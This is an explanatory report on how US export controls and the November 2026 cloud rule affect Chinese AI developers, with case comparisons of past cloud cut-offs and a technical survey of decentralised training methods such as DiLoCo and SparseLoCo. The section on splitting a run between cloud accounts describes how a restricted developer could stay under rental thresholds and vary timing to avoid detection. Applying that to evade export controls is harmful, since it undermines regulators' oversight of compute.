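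Finally, the controls took years to have their full effect. Chips bought before a ban keep working for several years. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the rules tightened in October 2023, so R1's success in January 2025 was weak evidence of how well the tighter rules worked. The December 2024 restrictions on memory began to limit Huawei only in 2026, as its stockpile ran down.

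Several of these buffers ran out at about the same time. By the end of November 2026, Huawei's foreign memory was nearly gone, Nvidia had stopped selling Hopper chips to China, and the United States had restricted large rentals abroad. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combined short-term effect to The Korea Times as a "total lockdown". Companies that build applications on existing models had noticed little, since few of them train their own. Chinese models released in early 2027 will still have been trained mostly on compute that developers obtained before these changes. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, that will be much stronger evidence that the controls work than anything in the first four years. If the lag stays at seven months while Chinese developers train on Chinese chips, it will be hard to argue that the controls hold back the quality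 of their models.

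## What happened when rented compute was withdrawn

Chinese companies that couldn't buy enough Nvidia chips rented them in other countries, and the American rule of November 2026 put most of that rented compute at risk. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so at the end of November there was more evidence of expected losses than of actual ones. In several earlier cases, Western companies cut off customers in Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The outcomes are known, but those cases involved far less AI compute.

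### How renting abroad grew

Chinese organisations began with small contracts. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports, for example, that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through an intermediary, on an Amazon account to use A100s and H100s. A research institute in Suzhou sought 500 servers with eight A100s each.

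Large Chinese companies also moved training abroad in 2025. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that training abroad rose steadily from April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20 chip. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot, Chinese developers technically complied with the export rules by leasing the chips they used from non-Chinese operators.

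Tan (2026) describes two deals in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Their combined speed is that of roughly 5,000 H100s, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed contracts for five to seven years.

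Chinese companies could also have rented chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they preferred other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. The companies had less freedom to own chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

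ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had about 94% of the compute at foreign sites in Epoch AI's records with links to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest was at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. From January to October 2026, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. An authority checking whether these rentals had stopped could therefore start with four sites, although smaller or better hidden rentals wouldn't appear in Epoch AI's records.

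### How much of China's compute is rented

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad. Its total for Chinese compute, which also includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, was 4.6 million H100-equivalents according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, so 22% was rented. Business Standard reports the institute's figure for the rented share as a quarter by the end of 2026. The institute expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million H100-equivalents, or about a third, by the end of 2027. It made that forecast before the rule came out, so the forecast describes what Chinese companies might have had without the rule.

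Other researchers have arrived at similar amounts of rented compute but at different shares:

| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 22 to 25% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
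| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | About a third |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the amount of compute China rents rose slightly between April and November, but the rented share fell because the estimated total rose much more. ChinaTalk put China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in April. In November it estimated that China rented 1.2 million, or a fifth of its compute, which implies a total of about 6 million. Some of that increase is growth and some comes from a new model, which ChinaTalk calls illustrative. The estimates of rented compute are therefore more consistent than the estimates of the total.

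The wide range in the table comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). King's lower figure is the total of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. She calculates the upper figure by starting with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracting China's own chips, chips owned by companies with no cloud business, and chips used by American AI developers. This leaves about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Nobody knows for certain, because cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as she is aware, don't tell the American government either.

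Rented compute matters more for training than its share of Chinese developers' total compute suggests, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models.

### Access was shrinking before the rule

Developers had some warning. On 29 August, eleven weeks before BIS issued the rule, AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department planned to restrict remote access that autumn. The rule gave existing services another 90 days, so a company that read the report had nearly six months to prepare.

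Suppliers began to limit rentals to Chinese companies during that time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The instruction was verbal and didn't apply to existing leases, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

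Chinese companies paid more for the compute they could still get. One source said that a provider had proposed charging Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, 30 to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Companies there also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the shortage, but these cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as the first stage of inference.

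These changes make the rule's effect harder to isolate. Tencent, for example, lost its Oracle lease before BIS published anything, though Oracle may well have acted because it expected a rule.

### What companies said in the first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that he expected delays in training the next versions of Tencent's models. A day later Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, and said it was still assessing the consequences. Neither company gave a figure for the compute it might lose or the length of any delay.

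The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, cites anonymous sources on Moonshot, one of the smaller developers. It says that Moonshot prefers overseas providers and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 would be due around January 2027 on that schedule, but one source now expects it in the middle of that year. If the time between releases depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that Moonshot expected to lose about half of its compute. The same source said that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference.

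An observer could easily blame the rule for too much of Z.ai's delay in releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The company missed its planned November release date, when the rule had hardly begun to apply. A source attributed the delay partly to American developers' better defences against distillation, but said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design allows GLM-5.4 to match models with two to three trillion.

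Moonshot has been looking for substitutes. It plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and it has tried to rent compute in Europe. One source said the European talks covered clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells for inference. That would be about 18,000 H100-equivalents, or 24 times the threshold. The rule also applies in Europe, so a provider would need a licence for such a deal. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* says Moonshot has reportedly also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia.

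DeepSeek is probably less exposed because it was already moving to domestic chips. Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its V5 model in 2027.

### What anyone has measured

The closest thing to a measured effect so far is spare capacity in Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that the region had more compute than it could rent out after the rule. This suggests that Chinese customers were renting less, or at least that operators were no longer signing new contracts with them. Operators may struggle to replace these customers. According to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*, Chinese companies account for 30% of demand from the largest cloud and platform companies in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, and one group in Singapore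 told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

Scores on model tests can't yet show whether the rule had an effect. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. But Moonshot must have done most or all of the work on K3.1 Pro before the rule came into force. Tom's Hardware also mentions an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, a prediction that depends on distillation becoming harder as well as on compute.

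ChinaTalk has modelled how much later Chinese companies could reach a given amount of compute because of the rule, counting the compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops. ChinaTalk's headline figure is a six-month delay, which corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute if the relationship is roughly linear.

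About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule will stop. BIS expects around a hundred more licence applications a year and hasn't said how it will decide them. The exemption for recommender systems could also be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance uses a lot of compute to choose which videos to show, so some of what it rents may qualify. If BIS accepted claims to the exemption without much checking, ByteDance could keep most of its chips and perhaps use some of them for training. Other Chinese companies could rent through intermediaries to conceal their identity.

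ChinaTalk expects a six-month delay in compute to cause a shorter delay in model capability, since developers can copy known methods and distil stronger models. They would still need chips to run those models for users, and the threshold is low enough to cover large inference clusters.

### Russia after February 2022

Western cloud companies withdrew from Russia slowly. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers based in Russia, and Microsoft suspended new sales there. Many existing customers kept their services for another two years. In March 2024 Microsoft told Russian companies that it would suspend access to many of its business cloud products because of European Union sanctions.

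The withdrawal had little visible effect on Russia's two main AI developers, the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber, because both had their own supercomputers. At the end of 2021, Yandex's three largest machines together had about 3,800 A100s, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. In June 2022, Yandex published YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter language model it had trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. Sber launched its GigaChat chatbot in April 2023, and Yandex introduced YandexGPT a month later.

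Russian developers could therefore keep working, but expanding their compute was harder. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and American export controls covered its best chips. The three Yandex machines had about 1% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Yandex may have obtained more chips through intermediaries since then, so the real gap could have been smaller. Many Russian programmers also left the country in 2022, and foreign investment dried up, so lost compute does not explain the whole gap. The loss of foreign clouds was probably one of the less important causes, because these two companies relied on them so little for training.

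### Parler

Parler was an American social network popular with supporters of President Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the United States Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend Parler's cloud account the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline in the early hours of 11 January. Parler asked a federal court to make Amazon restore the service, but the judge refused on 21 January.

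Parler reopened on 15 February, five weeks after going offline, on servers from SkySilk, a small hosting company in California. Parler's chief executive had said that other suppliers abandoned it at the same time as Amazon, which probably explains much of the delay. The company needed only one willing host with enough ordinary servers.

### Microsoft's two suspensions in 2025

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it received no notice. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and took Microsoft to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after suspending them, so Nayara had both a substitute email provider and its old supplier within two weeks.

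The other suspension concerned Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

By then the unit had apparently moved its data. According to the Guardian, it transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Copying that much data would take 74 days at 10 gigabits per second, or about ten days at 75. A large customer with fast links can evidently move even a big archive quickly when it expects a cut-off. The reports include little information on how well the unit replaced the AI services it lost.

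### How far the cases compare

| Customer | What it lost or may lose | Notice | Who would still serve it | Substitute and time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers, 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 90 days, after 11 weeks of public reports | Foreign providers with a licence; providers in the United States | None yet on that scale |
| Russian AI developers, from 2022 | Some foreign cloud services | Up to two years for existing customers | Russian providers | Their own machines; little visible interruption |
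| Parler, 2021 | Hosting for a social network | About a day | At least one small provider | SkySilk; five weeks |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Email and messaging | None, according to Nayara | Indian providers | Rediff; Microsoft returned after about eight days |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Storage and some AI services | None announced, but press reports seven weeks earlier | Reportedly Amazon | Data moved within days; recovery of AI services unknown |

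How much each customer had to replace explains the differences between these cases much better than how much notice it got. Nayara had the least notice and recovered fastest, while Chinese developers have had months of notice and still have no replacement for most of what they may lose. At $2.35 an hour per GPU, the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026, a million H100s would cost about $1.7 billion a month. Email for an oil company or hosting for a social network costs a tiny fraction of that, and thousands of companies can provide it.

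The effect also depends on who refuses service. Amazon's refusal to host Parler bound only Amazon, and European sanctions didn't stop an Indian company from providing email to Nayara. Russian developers could fall back on machines that were already in Russia. In each case, whoever imposed the restriction couldn't block the substitute. Chinese developers have fewer substitutes because the November rule covers American chips in almost any foreign data centre. The main compute it doesn't cover is in Chinese-made chips, which are in short supply. Chinese developers may be able to use American data centres for now, but ChinaTalk expects the government to close that gap.

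An ordinary website's recovery is a poor guide to what would happen to a training cluster. A website runs on general-purpose servers, which nearly every hosting company has. Its operator can spread the work over many small machines or several providers, and can open to half its users if it finds only half the servers it wants. A large training run needs a whole cluster at once. SkySilk, a small hosting company, was able to host Parler, but no company of that size could have replaced one of the big Johor sites.

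Parler was worse off in one respect than a developer that loses its training cluster, because it had no product for five weeks. The developer can keep selling its existing models as long as it has enough chips left for inference, so Moonshot's customers might notice nothing for months except that the next model was late.

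## How a model is trained over ordinary internet links

A developer that has lost its clusters might still find thousands of GPUs in universities, small companies and private homes. To train a large model on them, it has to make them work as one cluster while connected only by the internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish this from the approach of hyperscalers that link their own data centres by cable. In a pooled network, which most researchers call decentralised, many owners contribute GPUs and each uses its existing internet connection.

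Pooling can work for small models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 training run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. A standard server with eight GPUs would have needed more than three months. Larger models are harder to train this way because the machines have to exchange much more data.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites have to combine their corrections after every batch of text, and none can start the next batch until the exchange is finished.

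Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare internet connections with the links inside a cluster. GPUs in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. Messages sent over the internet take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, compared with a few microseconds inside a cluster.

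Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and underlies R1. It assumed an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, typical for a home. Each correction takes up 32 bits per parameter, and each site has to send and receive about that much:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. With one 8.3-day exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. Even at 1 gigabit per second, they would take about 320 years. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange could finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

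### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round of it:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text.
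3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ, which gives its net change, Δ.
4. The sites average their net changes, use the average to update θ, and start the next round from the result.

In step 4, the update usually includes momentum, which means that it also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.

The net change over 500 steps takes up no more space than the correction from one step, so exchanging every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the number of exchanges would fall from 235,000 to 470, and their total time from over 5,000 years to 11 years.

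DiLoCo does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training. Each site's parameters drift in a slightly different direction while it trains alone, and averaging them can cancel out part of what each site learned.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 14 sites took part, each with eight H100s. The sites trained alone for 100 steps at a time, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips were training about 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on its Capabilities Index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute.

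A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait. Google DeepMind has since adapted the method for its own use, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant data centres. It needs 0.84 gigabits per second between eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data-parallel training, according to NeuronFeed's *google deepmind unveils decoupled diloco for distributed ai training*. So better methods for slow links also help the companies with the biggest clusters. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead for this reason, and point out that these methods don't reduce the compute that training takes.

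### Sending less in each exchange

Developers can also make each update smaller. One way is quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of the usual 32, and Streaming DiLoCo uses 4. With 4 bits, an exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take about a day instead of eight, and all 470 would take 16 months.

Another way is to send only the largest entries in the update. SparseLoCo combines this with quantisation and DiLoCo's long rounds. Each participant keeps a store of whatever it has not yet sent and adds it to the next round's update. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, give the following equations for participant r, here in slightly simplified notation:

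Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of Δ̂ᵣ over all participants)

Here Δᵣ is the participant's net change after training on its own, and eᵣ is its store of unsent changes. Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of numbers and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds the remaining entries to very few bits, and Δ̂ᵣ is the message the participant sends. The number α sets the size of the update, and β, usually 0.95, makes old entries in the store fade slowly.

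The store matters because a small change may be important if it recurs. With β at 0.95, an entry that changes by the same amount every round can build up to 20 times that amount in the store, so it will probably become large enough to send. If an entry goes up in one round and down in the next, the changes mostly cancel out.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using 10 billion tokens and eight participants. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column is the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

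| Method | Loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

When SparseLoCo sent 3.12% of the entries, it almost matched ordinary training while sending about 890 times less data. It also did better than DiLoCo, which sent every entry. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the store of unsent changes does the same job as DiLoCo's momentum. When they removed the momentum from DiLoCo, its loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. Their largest test model had only two billion parameters. Several of the researchers work for Covenant AI, the company that has used SparseLoCo at the largest scale.

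In SparseLoCo, each participant sends different entries and downloads everyone else's messages, so the amount it downloads grows with the number of participants. This is manageable with 20 participants but would be difficult with thousands, unless some machines combined the messages first. In ordinary averaging, each machine handles about the same amount of data however many take part, because machines can add updates together along the way.

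### Giving each machine some of the layers

All of these methods need a full copy of the model at every site. At two bytes per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up 1.3 terabytes, far more than a single GPU can hold.

Pipeline splitting avoids this by giving each machine a few of the model's layers. The first machine runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the results to the second, which continues with the next layers, and so on to the end of the model. The corrections then pass through the layers in reverse order. Many pieces of text are in progress at once, so the machines don't have to wait for one piece to go all the way through.

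Wider models, whose layers pass on more numbers per token, suit this method better. Doubling the width doubles the data passing between machines but roughly quadruples the calculation in each layer, so communication takes up a smaller share of the training time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* credits this finding to SWARM, a pipeline system from 2023.

But the machines have to pass on results for every small piece of text, so they cannot save traffic by waiting for 500 steps and have to compress the results instead. Avraham and colleagues reduced them by a factor of about 100 and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 parts, with each message compressed from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At the network's median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, compression shortens each transfer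 from 1.3 seconds to about 0.02. The model trained at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect from the same chips in one place.

In pipeline networks, several machines usually hold the same layers and have to average their parameters from time to time, much as in DiLoCo. Some developers also put different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different machines. In a data centre, developers often split the arithmetic within a single layer too, but this creates so much traffic that they normally keep it inside one server. Avraham and colleagues did not try splitting layers this way over the internet.

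### Sharing out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links because much of the work is running the model, which doesn't require machines to exchange corrections. A large group of machines generates attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a smaller group uses the scores to update the model. The smaller group then sends out the new parameters.

The machines that generate attempts download more data than they upload. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so downloading it at 60 megabits per second would take 2.4 hours. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, which the same connection could upload in a few milliseconds. The machines also don't have to wait for each new version of the model. Epoch AI notes that in asynchronous training they often use a version that is two to five updates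 old.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest pooled reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts. The system discarded every group of attempts that all scored the same, because such a group does not show which answers the model should prefer. This increased the number of attempts needed, and generating them took four times as much compute as updating the model. About 80% of the compute therefore went into work that can tolerate slow links.

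INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model from Alibaba, so only the last stage of its training used pooled GPUs. It's unclear how much this stage improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite test results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, although the cause could be general problems with reinforcement learning rather than pooling. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in an ordinary cluster.

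### What it costs in quality

Charles and colleagues measured how DiLoCo's results change with the number of sites. They trained models of seven sizes on one, two, four and eight sites, with an exchange every 30 steps, and compared the loss with that of ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens. Three of the seven sizes show the pattern:

| Parameters | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
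|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Training across more sites produces a worse model, but the difference shrinks as models get larger. With few sites, DiLoCo can do slightly better than ordinary training because its momentum helps. Charles and colleagues confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

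Small differences in loss can correspond to large amounts of compute. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that a developer training across eight sites instead of one would need about 1.5 times as much compute to get the same model.

Epoch AI also made what it calls a naive estimate for 10,000 sites. If every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, the calculation is:

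number of eightfold increases = log 10,000 ÷ log 8 ≈ 4.43

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

So a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. This figure is very uncertain, because Charles and colleagues tested at most eight sites.

The penalty might be smaller than sixfold for a large model. The gap at eight sites fell from 3.9% to 1.1% as the test models grew, and a developer with 10,000 sites would presumably train a model with far more than 2.4 billion parameters.

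But it might also be larger, because the calculation assumes that each doubling of the number of sites increases the loss by the same amount. In the tests, going from four sites to eight increased the loss by more than either earlier doubling, at all seven model sizes. Each site would also have too little text to work with. If 10,000 sites shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get only 6,300 tokens per step, or a few pages of text. Its corrections would be much less reliable than those of a site with an eighth of the batch. The developer could use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size they add little.

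### Splitting a run between cloud accounts

The evidence that training works across eight sites is much better than the evidence for thousands, and the eight sites could be rented clusters. A developer facing a limit on the size of each rental could split one training run across several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring.

A cluster just below the 12 million TPP threshold in the American rule of November 2026 can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Eight such clusters linked over the internet could perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by 1.5 to account for the loss of quality gives the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. That is three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but about a fortieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

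The rule counts sites that work together as one, but each provider might see only an ordinary rental below the limit. Heim and colleagues expected providers to look for heavy traffic between chips as one sign of training. With DiLoCo, that traffic stays inside each cluster, and very little passes between clusters. INTELLECT-1's sites contacted each other only about every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. A provider might still notice how much data a cluster sends and to which addresses, but providers would have to share information with each other to recognise a divided run from that.

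### Covenant-72B

The largest test of pooled training so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with at most 20 in any one round and 16.9 on average. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which is closer to a small company's server than a home computer.

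The participants trained the model with SparseLoCo on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. In each round they trained alone for 30 steps and then exchanged compressed updates. Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146, which follows from the settings they used. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent the 64 largest. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

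64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Each update was 146 times smaller than a full correction, and participants sent one only every 30 steps. In total, they uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full corrections after every step.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an exchange that took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time. The number of tokens per round implies that they ran at around 23% of their peak speed overall. This is within the 15 to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary clusters, so the slow links don't seem to have wasted much of the chips' capacity.

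Lidin and colleagues report connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading 19 other updates would take another ten. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the total would be about a minute and a half, which is much closer. In that case, participants had links of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes. If the limits were in megabits, the chips would have been idle for more than a third of the time.

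The run also depended on Cloudflare, a cloud company, which stored each participant's updates for the others to download. A regulator could try to stop such a run by ordering Cloudflare to close the accounts, but the participants could probably move to another storage provider.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models of similar size that other developers trained in ordinary clusters. The scores are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

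| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B clearly performs in the same range as K2 and LLaMA-2, the two models trained on ordinary clusters, but its lead on MMLU probably comes from its training data. It scored 62.5% on MMLU, below both of them, before a short final phase of training on higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. After further training for conversation, it scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2 and 52.2% for LLaMA-2. It scored higher than both on MATH, a harder test.

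These comparisons can't isolate the effect of pooling, because the three models were trained on different data. Isolating it would require training the same model on the same text in one cluster, which nobody appears to have done at this size. Avraham and colleagues did this for the much smaller Pluralis-8B and found only a small difference.

The comparison models are also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and K2 came out in 2024. Developers have since trained models on far more text, such as the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. So Covenant-72B shows that a pooled network could, nearly three years later, roughly match a good openly available model from 2023.

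It was also a small run by current standards:

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about an eighth of what DeepSeek-R1 took and roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The network was also small. Its twenty participants, with eight B200s each, had about as much computing power as 360 H100s. A restricted company could get more than twice as much from a single rental just below the limit in the November 2026 rule. But each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to about 18 H100s, which would have been slightly over the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters.

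### Runs with more parameters

Several developers have announced larger models, but none appears to have finished a larger training run, measured in FLOP. The table applies the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token to five pooled runs:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | DiLoCo |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Compressed updates after every step |
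| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | SparseLoCo |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Pipeline splitting |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Pipeline splitting |

Consilience, from the company Nous Research, used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give. So a large pooled run can still produce a weak model.

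Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training it after about two days to save money. Cruz calls the run a demonstration that the system works at this size. It used 48 A100s in five American data centres and processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the run would have taken nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

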